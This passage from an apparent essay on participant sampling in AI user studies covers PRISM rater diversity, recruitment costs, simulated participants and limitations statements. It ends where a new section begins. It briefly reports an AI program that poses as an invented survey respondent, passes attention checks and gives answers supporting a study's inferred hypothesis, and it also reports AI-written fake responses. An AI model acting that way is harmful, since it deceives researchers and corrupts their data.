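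The humanlike ratings in the first experiment rose with age until about 48 and then fell, which matters for student samples. Based on the published coefficients, a 20-year-old would rate the same chatbot roughly half a point lower than a 48-year-old. That difference is larger than the increase from the humanlike design in the second experiment.

This study's participants came from commercial survey panels, and the researchers describe the samples as nationally representative. They asked about education, but the article gives no breakdown of it, so it is unclear whether the samples skewed towards highly educated people. Such incomplete reporting is common in neighbouring fields. According to *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?*, a review of research on how people interact with robots, only 270 of 827 studies reported education clearly, and 239 of those reported highly educated participants.

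The samples may be skewed. Everyone had to be online, belong to a survey panel and type a conversation, which the Nigerians did in English. The researchers also dropped 1,693 people, mostly for failing attention checks, which may have disproportionately removed people with little schooling. The panels in Nigeria and India presumably cover a narrower slice of the population than the panel in Germany.

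If White and Muthukrishna are right, such a skew would make the countries look too similar, and the true gap in humanlike ratings would be larger than 0.7 points. The skew could also make the gap look too large, because people in poorer countries who join online panels may be unusually keen on technology and so give higher ratings. Ratings did not vary significantly with how much people already used AI, which is some evidence against this. Publishing the ratings by education within each country would help to settle the matter, though with 100 people per country, the groups would be small.

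### PRISM and the people who choose the model

AI developers also use human judgements to train their models. They ask people which of several answers is better and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. An unrepresentative sample therefore distorts research findings and also builds the raters' tastes into the product.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) wanted to widen the range of people who rate AI models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific in November and December 2023. Participants completed a survey about themselves, and 1,396 went on to talk to the models. In some conversations they could discuss anything, and in others they had to choose a subject close to their values or a controversial one. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated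 each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations.

Newer models have long replaced all 21, so the ranking itself is now history. The test of who gets to choose is still useful. It worked as follows:

1. Pick a group to make the choice, for example American men, and draw 100 of them at random.
2. Find the model with the highest average rating among those 100.
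3. Look up how a different group, such as all the Americans in the sample or only the women and non-binary people, rated that model.
4. Repeat with new random draws, and compare the results with those for 100 people drawn from the whole American sample.

When only men chose the model, the American sample as a whole tended to rate it lower than when a mixed group chose. When 100 white participants chose, the sample as a whole did slightly better than with a mixed group, but the non-white participants did worse. Smaller groups of 10, 20 or 50 people were more likely to choose a poorly rated model. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

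The comparison shows which way of choosing raters did better, but not that the differences were large. Part of the gap may come from what people talked about and not from their tastes. Older participants, for instance, talked more about elections and travel, and models are better at some subjects than others. Kirk and colleagues say this test cannot separate the two explanations. Both are reasons for a developer who wants a model that serves everybody to vary the raters.

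Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models separately by region. Llama-7b, a small model from Meta, fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral-7b, a small French model, rose seven among those from Africa. But these changes may be largely chance, because only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings.

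### PRISM's education profile

PRISM is not a student-heavy sample in the ordinary sense, since students made up 12.7% of it. Graduates are the larger problem.

| Highest education | Share of PRISM participants |
|---|---|
| Graduate or professional degree | 16.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42.5% |
| Some university, no degree | 15.7% |
| Vocational | 8.3% |
| Completed secondary school | 13.9% |
| Less than secondary school | 2.9% |
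| Preferred not to say | 0.6% |

Nearly three quarters of Kirk and colleagues' participants had been to university, and 59% had a degree. That is lower than in the five earlier human feedback datasets they compare theirs with, where 64% to 100% of the raters who gave their details had degrees, but still far above the general population. The British and American samples had quotas for age, ethnicity and gender but not for education, and online panels tend to attract graduates. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a study of 465 Americans on Prolific, 49.7% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 34.1% in census data.

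The sample is also less varied than the figure of 75 countries suggests, because that figure counts countries of birth. Participants lived in only 38 countries, and almost half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. They all had to be fluent in English, and every African worker on Prolific who met the entry rules was in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and describe the sample as skewed towards white, Western and educated people. Muthukrishna had similarly complained in Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* that psychology's online convenience samples from around the world are only superficially diverse.

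PRISM only partly avoids the problem. It includes 613 people without a degree, more than many studies do. But White and Muthukrishna would expect an English-speaking graduate in Mexico City to be more like an American than most Mexicans are. Regional differences in taste may therefore be larger than they appear in PRISM.

In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues went back to the PRISM participants for *PRISM-X* (2026), and 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary model, and the second was given a description of the user in its instructions. The third had extra training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the fourth had extra training that also took account of each user's own ratings.

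On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the ordinary model and the personal version 5.8 points above. Adding the description to the instructions lowered ratings by 3.6 points. Most of the gain came from training on other people's ratings, and fitting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points.

The experiment had no version trained on a narrow group, such as graduates alone, so a less varied pool of raters might have done as well. The 530 were also a subset of the original 1,500, so the follow-up brought in no new kinds of people.

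It showed how quickly familiarity with AI changes. Among participants who returned, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Their wishes for how an AI should behave changed much less, and 92% agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences. Differences in values between students and others could therefore last longer than differences in experience, which may fade in a few years.

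The same team tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for the participants by giving it each person's profile and having it play that person. It ranked the four chatbots correctly overall, but when it held its own conversations it picked the person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The simulated users were also far more alike than the real ones. Simulating the people missing from a sample would therefore be a poor substitute for recruiting them.

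PRISM's public data could be used to test whether education affects which model people prefer, a test Kirk and colleagues did not report. A researcher could let 100 participants with degrees choose a model, see how those without degrees rate it, and then swap the groups. If the choices suited both groups equally well, the surplus of graduates would matter less for choosing a model. But only 43 of the 1,500 participants had not completed secondary school, so the test could reveal little about people who left school early.

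## What a more varied sample costs

Researchers often say they study students because students are cheap. Five recent studies of how people use or judge AI systems report enough about pay to check this claim.

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 computer science students from their own university test a programming assistant that offers help unasked. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, went through 16 computer science students' chat logs with them to see how they use chatbots for coursework. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, compared a chatbot with a dashboard for factory decisions, using volunteers from one Italian and one British university. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, recruited adults through open calls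 on social media and showed them manipulative and neutral chatbot replies. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had people on Prolific rate 18 chatbot answers each. Some answers were wrong, and most participants' sets included refusals.

| Participants | Pay per person | Time | Pay per hour | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 computer science students (Pu) | $40 | About 90 minutes | $26.67 | $720 |
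| 25 university volunteers (Figliè) | Nothing | Not comparable | Nothing | Nothing |
| 16 computer science students (Lin) | 50 yuan | About 90 minutes | 33 yuan, or just under $5 | 800 yuan |
| 34 adults found through social media (Shi) | $20 | 60–90 minutes | $13–20 | $680 |
| 600 Prolific members (Nahar) | $2.94 | 17 minutes (median) | $10.64 | $1,764 |

Pu's students earned about two and a half times as much per hour as the Prolific members. Pu works in Toronto and the paper doesn't specify the currency, but even if the $40 was Canadian, the hourly rate was still a little under 20 US dollars. So students are only clearly cheaper when they take part for nothing or when local pay is low. The tasks also differed, since Pu needed people who could write a program in front of a researcher, while almost any adult who reads English could do Nahar's task.

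The Prolific sample was the most varied in age, ranging from 18 to 84 with a mean of 43, but it was much less varied in education and AI use. About 64% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about a third of American adults, and 73% used AI tools at least a few times a week.

Shi and colleagues wanted a mix of ages and occupations and paid more per hour than Nahar's team, but everyone they recruited was between 18 and 29, and half were 21 or younger. Open calls on social media presumably spread through the researchers' own contacts, so they can bring in much the same people as a notice on campus. Of the 20 volunteers whose results Figliè and colleagues analysed, 18 had a background in computer science, although the tasks imitated the work of industrial managers.

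### One study priced five ways

The table shows what a hypothetical study would cost with each of five kinds of sample. In the study, 200 people use a chatbot for an hour on their own computers, unsupervised.

| Sample | Pay | Other charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus pool | 200 × $15 = $3,000 | None | $3,000 |
| Online panel | 200 × $15 = $3,000 | Commission of a third of pay: $1,000 | $4,000 |
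| Quota sample from the same panel | 200 × $15 = $3,000 | Commission: $1,000; $5 a person for filling quotas: $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Probability panel | Included in the price | 200 × $100 = $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Working professionals | 200 × $50 to $150 = $10,000 to $30,000 | $25 a person for finding and screening them: $5,000 | $15,000 to $35,000 |

The professionals' pay is what METR offered experienced programmers, $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 in its second. The other figures are assumptions. The $15 falls within the range that Shi and colleagues paid. The commission, the quota charge, the recruitment cost and the probability panel's price are round guesses, so a researcher planning a real study would need current prices.

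The ranking doesn't depend much on the guesses. If the commission were half of pay instead of a third, the online panel would cost $500 more. If the probability panel charged $50 a person instead of $100, it would still cost twice as much as the quota sample. A campus pool that gives course credit costs nothing in pay, which is probably the main reason researchers use one.

On these figures, a quota sample costs $10 more per person than a student sample, and a probability panel costs another $75. The quota sample is good value if the quotas cover the traits that matter. PRISM's quotas left out education, and most of its participants had degrees. Adding an education quota might not cost much more if the panel has enough members who left school early.

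### People who fail the checks

Researchers discard some of the people they recruit, usually because these people didn't read the questions. In the first humanlike-chatbot experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues excluded 481 people to reach a sample of 1,100. Of these, 342 failed an attention check, 32 gave inattentive written answers, and 107 didn't meet the panel company's own standards. In the second experiment, they excluded 1,212 people to reach 2,400. The exclusions were 30% and 34% of everyone who completed the survey or tried to.

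The cost of a usable participant is the price per participant divided by the share of participants the researcher keeps. If the researcher discards 34% of the quota sample but still has to pay for them, the price of $25 a person becomes about $38 per usable participant. Under some contracts the panel company pays for discarded participants instead, and presumably builds that cost into its price.

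Nahar and colleagues excluded only one of their 600 participants for failing a check. They had also set Prolific's controls to reject submissions that were unusually fast or looked AI-written, but don't report how many people this excluded. The two studies differ in their countries, panels and checks, so the gap doesn't show that one panel's members are more careful than another's.

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) compared costs more directly in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*. They ran the same survey on four commercial platforms and in a university's student pool, then divided what they spent on each by the number of people who gave good answers.

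| Source | Cost per good respondent |
|---|---|
| Prolific | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch, which vets online workers | $2.00 |
| MTurk | $4.36 |
| Qualtrics, a survey company | $8.17 |
| Student pool | $0.00 |

The student sample was free, but it took the longest to collect, and the students were less likely than people on Prolific and CloudResearch to pass the checks and follow instructions. The dollar amounts come from one short survey run before chatbots were common, and the ratios between platforms may have changed since.

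Replacing careless participants is usually cheaper than keeping them. Suppose a fifth of participants click at random, which shrinks a measured effect to 80% of its true size. Detecting the smaller effect equally reliably takes 1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56 times as many people as a sample with no careless participants. Excluding the careless fifth and recruiting replacements takes only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many.

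### Translation, home visits and researchers' time

Nahar and colleagues recruited all 600 people on one day in February 2026. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues needed just over seven weeks for the 1,100 people in their first experiment, which ran in nine languages. Before launch, people from all ten countries tested the chatbot. For the second experiment, the researchers also gave it a suitable local name in each language.

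Participants' written comments also took extra work to analyse. The researchers translated a sample of the comments into English and agreed on a list of 38 themes. Two of them then independently sorted another 100 people's comments, and their average agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement came from rare themes. An AI model then sorted all 1,100 people's comments in the original languages, matching the human labels only moderately well. A team studying one campus in one language avoids most of this work. The researchers had planned to include China but dropped it because the model's provider was not accessible there, a problem that money couldn't solve.

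In studies with a researcher present, staff time is a much larger expense than participant pay. Pu's 18 sessions took about 27 hours, Lin's 16 took 24 hours, and Shi's 34 took between 34 and 51 hours. Pu's team then analysed 1,004 exchanges between participants and the assistant. Two hundred one-hour sessions would take one person five working weeks, whoever the participants were.

Sessions off campus take longer. Older people and people without a home computer are the hardest to include, because an online study reaches only those who are already online. Suppose 30 of the 200 participants in the invented study need a home visit. If each visit takes three hours of staff time at $30 an hour, plus $15 for the participant and $10 towards a loaned laptop, a visit costs $115. The 30 visits would cost $3,450, more than the whole campus sample. These prices are assumptions too, but they show why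 studies that advertise for "adults" seldom include many people over 70. The oldest person in Nahar's sample was 84 but had joined an online panel, which is unusual at that age.

### Answers written by AI

A newer problem with online recruitment is AI-generated responses. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, surveyed programmers about a design for a tool that helps them check AI-written code. They got 97 responses and flagged 54 as AI-generated, leaving 43. They based this on the time taken, similarity to other responses, the link the respondent had followed to the survey, and traces of the instructions given to the AI.

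The true number of fakes may have been higher or lower than 54 out of 97. A leaked instruction is strong evidence of a fake, but a hurried person could also respond quickly, and a careful fake would show none of these signs. About 15 of the 43 remaining respondents had attended the team's earlier workshops, and the rest had found the survey on social media. If all the fakes also came through social media, they made up about two thirds of the social media responses.

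Ordinary attention checks probably can't keep AI-generated answers out of online surveys. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an AI program he had built to answer surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, kept its answers consistent with the person's invented background, and wrote in a style suited to their supposed education.

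Westwood's program could also infer a study's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. Such answers can produce an effect that isn't there, which makes AI respondents more dangerous than careless humans, whose random clicking shrinks effects. The test did not measure how many panel members use such a program.

Studies of AI use have an additional difficulty, because participants in the group without AI can open a chatbot in another window. Contractor and Reyes avoided most of this problem by bringing their Middlebury undergraduates into computer labs, and Pu's team recorded participants' screens in person. Testing students in a supervised room may therefore measure a chatbot's effects better than testing a more varied sample at home. Researchers could also supervise a varied sample, but they would have to pay for travel and staff time.

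### Simulated participants

A cheaper option might be to ask a language model to answer as, say, a retired welder of 70 would. In *Can Large Language Models Substitute Participant-Based Survey Studies?*, GPT-4o gave answers very close to those of human survey participants when the researchers first showed it examples of human answers, but it did poorly when they only told it to play a role. The paper recommends the method as a cheap complement to surveys. Some real people are still needed to supply the examples, and if they are all students, the model has little basis for answering as anyone else.

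The wider literature is less encouraging. *Synthetic Participants Generated by Large Language Models*, a review of 182 studies, finds four recurring problems: the models don't reason as people do, they misrepresent what people think, their answers seem more credible than they are, and they may be repeating studies from their training data. Different models and better instructions have helped only modestly, and the review recommends using simulated participants only in supporting roles.

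Some of the favourable results may come from studies not specifying which people a model should represent, since that makes a positive conclusion easier to reach. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups accurately. About 29% of the papers concluded that they do, 34% that they do in part, and 32% that they don't. More than a third never defined the target population. Of those, 45% reached a positive conclusion, compared with 22% of the papers that explicitly studied the United States.

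*Digital twins* are the most ambitious version. Each twin is a language model given a long record of one real person's answers so that it can reply in that person's place. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on 1,784 people and their twins. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The accuracy score is 1 if a twin always gives its person's exact answer, and it falls as the answers move apart.

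| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving digital twins hundreds of answers about a person made them hardly more accurate than giving them 14 facts such as age, income and religion. The extra answers did help the twins rank people, though the correlation was still weak.

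The twins' average on a typical outcome was off by 0.352 standard deviations. The average of a random sample of n real people is off by about 1/√n standard deviations, so the twins did about as well as eight real people (Peng and colleagues round this to ten). Adding more twins doesn't help, because the error comes from the model, not chance.

Researchers could instead add twins to a real sample and use the real answers to correct the model's errors. If the twins' answers correlate with people's at r, this can reduce the variance of an average by at most r², which is 4% here. Two hundred real people plus an unlimited number of twins would then give about the same precision as 208 real people.

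The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, whom a student-heavy sample leaves out. Their answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more favourable to technology than real people, for example to hiring by algorithm, which is a problem for a study of AI tools. However, they tracked individuals somewhat better on questions about technology than they did on average. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, which is now old. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall, but models have improved a great deal since.

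The twins are not cheap to create either. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes the survey behind them, in which 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.42 hours answering questions. Paying them at Nahar's hourly rate would cost about $53,000. Other researchers can now reuse the data for free, but only to simulate those people.

To simulate an experiment, a model must also predict the effect of a change correctly, which is harder than predicting the average answer. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) simulated the participants in vaccination trials. Models used as released, or trained only on related studies, misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimated effects varied erratically in size and direction. The paper concludes that a model can learn to reproduce the outcomes in its data without learning how an intervention changes them.

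Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, examine what a researcher has to assume when using simulated people in exploratory research and in confirmatory research, which tests a definite claim. Simulated people seem most useful early on, for finding a confusing question or choosing between two designs before paying real participants. They are a poor way to find out whether older adults respond to a chatbot as students do, because a researcher would have to recruit older adults to check the simulation.

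### Many students or a few varied people

With a fixed budget, a researcher can often choose between a large sample of students and a smaller, more varied one. The typical error of an estimate combines the bias with the error from chance:

typical error = √(bias² + SD² ÷ n)

SD is the standard deviation of individual gains (15 points in the earlier examples), and n is the number of people. Adding more students shrinks the second part but leaves the first unchanged.

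The table uses the prices assumed above: $15 for a student, $25 for a member of a quota sample and $100 for a member of a probability panel. As in the first invented example, students make up 90% of the student-heavy sample and 10% of the population. The last two columns show how far apart the two groups' gains must be before the more varied sample has the smaller typical error.

| Budget | Campus pool | Quota sample | Probability panel | Quota sample better if gains differ by more than | Probability panel better if gains differ by more than |
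|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 67 people | 40 | 10 | 1.9 points | 5.5 points |
| $5,000 | 333 people | 200 | 50 | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| $20,000 | 1,333 people | 800 | 200 | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |

A more varied sample is easier to justify as the budget grows. With $1,000, chance is the main problem, and a probability panel is worth its price only if students and other people respond very differently. With $20,000, the panel is worth its price even if they differ by little more than a point. A large student sample is therefore hardest to defend in a well-funded study, unless there is good evidence that the effect is about the same for everyone.

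These thresholds make the varied samples look somewhat better than they are. They are calculated as if the quota sample matched the population in everything that matters, but such samples usually contain too many graduates. They are also calculated as if everyone's answers were equally noisy, but Snowberg and Yariv found more noise outside the student sample. If the variance were 50% larger among the probability panel's members, the last figure in the table would rise from 1.2 to about 1.5 points.

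A small varied sample can also give a fair average without showing whom the tool helps, a weakness the formula leaves out. Fifty people drawn at random from this population would include about five students, too few to show whether students respond differently.

Interview studies such as Lin's and Shi's look for the kinds of problem people run into rather than estimating an average. Suppose one person in five outside universities struggles with a chatbot in a way that no student does. A random sample of 16 people from outside universities would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 600 students would include none. Even five factory managers would have given Figliè and colleagues a 67% chance of finding a problem that affects one manager in five.

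## How papers describe the limits of their samples

Researchers who can afford to recruit only students can still tell readers who was missing and what difference that might make. Three 2026 papers on how people use LLMs do this in different ways, and some of their statements are much more useful than others.

### Three statements

Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, tested whether a chatbot can measure personality as well as a standard 50-item questionnaire. Thirty-three people, recruited through social media and university channels, had 20 short conversations with a Google model and then answered the questionnaire. Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, and participants rated the two profiles as about equally accurate. The researchers list as a limitation that participants were "mostly young, educated, and tech-savvy"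 and that other people may interact differently with conversational AI.

Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was lopsided, but not whether a broader public would find the chatbot's profile more or less accurate. Older participants were slightly more critical of both the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's, so the average rating of about 4 out of 5 is probably a little higher than a broader public would give. Because they were more critical of both, the comparison between the two methods may still hold. This evidence is weak, with only 33 participants, but the limitations section could have included it.

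Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. They say they chose students because students generally knew LLMs but not Copilot. People new to LLMs would have needed a long introduction, and the study would have recorded their first reactions to LLMs in general. The researchers also acknowledge that the sample was skewed by age and gender (17 of the 20 were women).

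This explanation identifies a population, people who already use chatbots and are trying a new one. Readers can check it against the paper's list of each participant's experience. The sample roughly fits, since 18 of the 20 participants had used an LLM, though one of those 18 had used Bing AI, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot. The other two named only Siri.

The explanation does not cover one of the study's main findings, that participants trusted answers with citations and seldom checked them. One student who asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme got a link to a course on talking to people in distress, which was named after sage and thyme. In their results section, Seymour and colleagues link this trust to the participants' academic environment, where people assume that citations support the claims beside them. If they are right, students trust citations more than other people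 do, and the study overstates the problem for the general public. The limitations section omits this point, though it is probably the most useful thing a reader could know about the sample.

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, developed a ten-item form on which people rate how reliable a chatbot's answers seem. Student experimenters tried it on 193 adults recruited through university announcements and online advertisements. Before giving any results, the researchers list six things they do not claim, including that the form can detect false statements and that the study ranks chatbots. The last is "We do not claim population generality". They later add that the sample cannot support claims about differences in age, education or cultural background, and that they make none.

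This gives readers a clear limit on what the researchers can claim, but they seem to exceed it when they write that the ten items "are understood by ordinary users". Their evidence is that 41 of the 47 student experimenters thought their volunteers had understood the items, which is thin support for a claim about ordinary users. The list also gives no indication of what to expect from people outside the sample. A hospital that wants to give the form to patients in their eighties can learn from it only that nobody has checked how the form works for them.

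### Why the direction of the error matters

Müller and colleagues had participants ask chatbots trick questions about invented people and impossible events to provoke mistakes. They explain that the scores are therefore a lower bound on how reliable chatbots seem under this kind of questioning, and that ordinary use would probably produce higher scores. They also warn that the test conditions made the form's ten answers agree with one another more than they would in normal use. Because the researchers give the direction of both errors, readers can adjust for them.

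Researchers who study students can make their results more useful by saying which way the sample probably biases them. Suppose students gain 7 points from an AI writing tool, and an employer needs a gain of 10 points to justify the licences. If the researchers say only that their participants were students, the true gain for office workers could be 2 points or 14, and the employer cannot decide. If they say that students probably gained more than office workers would, and give a good reason, the employer can treat 7 points as an upper bound and decline. An employer who needs only 4 points would also want an estimate of the size of the error. Snowberg and Yariv similarly used student behaviour as a bound.

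A paper's claim about which way its student sample biases the results is only as good as the reason behind it. Peterson found no systematic pattern in how student results differed from those of other adults, so "students usually gain more" is not a good reason. Stating the wrong direction is worse than stating none, because it gives readers a false upper or lower limit on the effect.

### What most papers do

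In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) examined 206 user studies, published between 2012 and 2022, of AI systems that give reasons for their decisions. Only 107 of the papers reported the participants' country or region. For those papers, they recorded whether any conclusion went beyond the people studied.

| Where participants came from | Papers | Papers with a conclusion beyond the sample |
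|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD countries | 87 | 63 |
| Only non-WEIRD countries | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 107 | 75 |

Among these papers, 81% had only WEIRD participants, and 70% contained a conclusion that went beyond the sample. One pilot study, for example, concluded that "users are more interested in solutions to errors" than in why the errors happened. Papers with broad conclusions did not have significantly more varied samples. Of the 82 papers with participants from a single country or region, 56 contained a broad conclusion.

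The 70% figure depends on a strict rule, under which one sweeping sentence put a paper in the last column even if the rest of the paper was careful. A broad conclusion can also be justified if there is reason to think that nationality makes no difference. Peters and Carman accept this, but object that authors hardly ever gave such reasons, since 193 of the 206 papers showed no awareness that culture might affect the results. Peters and Carman recorded nationality but not student status, so their figures do not show how often authors extend student results to other adults.

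Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, reviewed 153 papers on LLMs from the CHI conferences of 2020 to 2024. Of these, 145 had a section on limitations, and 139 (91%) acknowledged some limit on the validity of their findings, most often to do with participants or settings. This seems better than what Peters and Carman found, but the two reviews are compatible, because Pang's team counted any acknowledged limit on validity, while Peters and Carman looked for one about culture. Papers that acknowledge some limit may still leave out the one that matters most.

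Pang and colleagues recorded which limitations authors acknowledged, without judging whether those were the right ones to acknowledge. They noted that the acknowledgements could be vague. The most common one about the language models themselves, found in 26 papers, was that the model made errors or had biases of an unspecified kind. Pang's team urges authors to name the errors so that readers can work out how a system might fail. Statements such as "our participants were mostly students" would also be more useful if they were more specific.

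Some researchers may not see their sample as a limit. Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (2025), in *REFLECTing SPERET*, asked 20 people who do eye-tracking research, which records where people look, to answer open questions about their own projects by hand. Many assumed that their findings hold for people generally, though the paper gives no count. One wrote that all humans are very similar in their basic perception and cognition. Another studied only how people process English but expected the project to explain spoken language and human behaviour in general. A third described the participants only as "Mostly students volunteering because we know them".

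The assumption is more reasonable for eye movements than for chatbot use, since basic perception probably varies less between people than skill with a new tool does. The researchers sampled were themselves a convenience sample, attending workshops on privacy and ethics. They may have been more reflective than their colleagues, in which case the study understates how common the assumption is. But eight of the 20 were master's students, who have had less time to learn caution, so the study could instead overstate it.

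### Statements, guidelines and journal rules

In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality". According to Peters and Carman, researchers use this statement to specify which population they studied and why they believe the sample represents it or a broader one. Peters and Carman recommend the statement to researchers who do not report their participants' cultural background.

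Here is what such a statement might look like for an invented student study of an AI writing tool:

> We studied 400 undergraduates at one English-speaking university in October 2026. Each wrote a timed opinion essay, and a random half could use the writing tool, which raised marks by an average of 5 points out of 100. We expect a similar gain for undergraduates at similar universities who write this kind of essay. Students who already used chatbots every week made up half of our sample and gained 9 points, while the others gained 1. Weekly users are rarer among adults in general, so our average probably overstates the gain for the public. Nobody in our sample writes for a living, and we cannot say whether people who do would gain more or less. We make no claims about essays written over several days or about later versions of the tool. We know of no reason the result should depend on the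 students' subject or sex.

Other researchers can test the statement's predictions and prove them wrong. The statement also gives a direction of error for the public, with a reason drawn from the data, and describes the direction for professional writers as unknown because the data provide no such reason. If marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 8-point difference between the two groups of students is accurate to within about 6 points. With 40 students instead of 400, it would be accurate only to within about 19 points, and the researchers would have no basis for naming a direction. In small studies, the reason has to come from earlier research.

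In recent guidance on LLM studies, Pang and colleagues advise authors to ask which participants would be representative and whether the sample reflects the population they claim to describe. They also suggest asking what preconceptions participants bring, because someone who has seen many advertisements for AI may pick up a new tool faster than someone who has seen none. Authors who build a tool should check whether it works for different users and report any mismatch between its intended users and the people they recruited. Those who use a model to simulate participants should ask how it can stand in for the target population. These questions are most useful before recruitment, when the answers can still change who takes part.

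*Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo, 2026) bases its advice on interviews with researchers who write and review papers about LLM tools, and on comments from six senior colleagues. It covers prompts, exact model versions, known failures and the reasons for using an LLM, but none of its headings for authors concerns who the participants are. This may be because it focuses on how authors describe the software. An author could follow all of its advice without mentioning that every participant was a student. The 2026 guidelines for randomised trials of AI do recommend defining the target population.

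Many of the people Felix Navarro and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer standards but feared rigid ones. One complained that reviewers tick off a "laundry list" of expected sections without asking whether a paper's methods suit its claims. Researchers who do interview studies similarly complain that reviewers ask for demographic details and larger samples whatever a study's aims. Seymour and colleagues accordingly describe their participants and setting in detail and leave readers to judge where else the findings might apply. This suits a study that aims to identify kinds of misunderstanding rather than estimate an average, but readers still need to know what is unusual about the participants.

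Some journals go further and restrict the samples themselves. In their 2022 review, Salminen et al. quote the instructions that the *Journal of Advertising Research* gave at the time. Authors had to describe their participant pool, report response rates and test whether people who declined differed from those who took part. The journal accepted students and MTurk workers for pilot studies but warned that using them in a main study would probably lead to "desk rejection", meaning rejection by an editor without peer review.

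A rule like this affects who takes part as well as how authors describe them. Students and crowdworkers often stood in for the intended users in the studies that Salminen et al. reviewed, so a similar rule in computing would have put many papers at risk. But the warning, as quoted, makes no exception for research about students, and it treats MTurk workers the same way. Many advertising experiments show everyone the same advertisement and then ask for an opinion, much like the survey experiments in which Coppock and colleagues found similar effects among MTurk workers and in national samples. Salminen et al. found that authors often gave too little detail to tell who had taken part, so they propose something milder, a template for describing participants.

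### Do such statements change what authors claim?

*It is OK to be a WEIRD science*, a Replication Index blog essay about psychology, calls the limitations paragraph a ritual. It argues that psychologists admit their sample was WEIRD, recommend that somebody else study other populations, and generalise anyway. The paragraph rarely changes how anyone interprets the findings, according to the essay, which proposes that researchers name the population they studied and limit their claims to it.

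The three papers from 2026 partly support this. None of their abstracts describes the participants beyond their number. Matšenas and colleagues describe their sample as young and tech-savvy, but also suggest that their method could partly replace questionnaires in dating, hiring and education. Müller and colleagues repeat five of their six disclaimers in the abstract, leaving out the one about the population. The researchers in the Boston essay study also stated limits that much of the press coverage omitted.

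The essay's remedy has a drawback, however. An employer reading about a student experiment wants to know what to expect from office workers. If the researchers claim nothing beyond their sample, the employer has to guess, knowing less about the experiment than they do. A prediction with a stated direction and reason is riskier for the researchers but more useful to the reader.

There are some signs that authors will revise their claims. An earlier version of Müller's paper had a subtitle about evaluating "hallucination-related behavior", meaning a chatbot's tendency to make things up. The later subtitle mentions only "perceived reliability", which matches the disclaimer that the form cannot detect false statements. The list of disclaimers may have prompted the change, or reviewers may have asked for both. Some authors interviewed by Felix Navarro and colleagues had played down AI in their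 titles and abstracts, partly because reviewers were tired of the subject. Authors who rewrite titles to please reviewers would probably add the word "students" if reviewers insisted.

This evidence is all indirect. A better test would be to count the sweeping conclusions in a journal's abstracts, using Peters and Carman's rule, before and after the journal began to require constraints on generality. But authors could satisfy that rule without telling readers much. Peters and Carman rewrote seven overbroad conclusions to show how to restrict them, and in three they changed only the tense, for instance from "users understand" to "users understood". Few readers would guess from the past tense that the users were all students.

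## Reweighting a student-heavy sample

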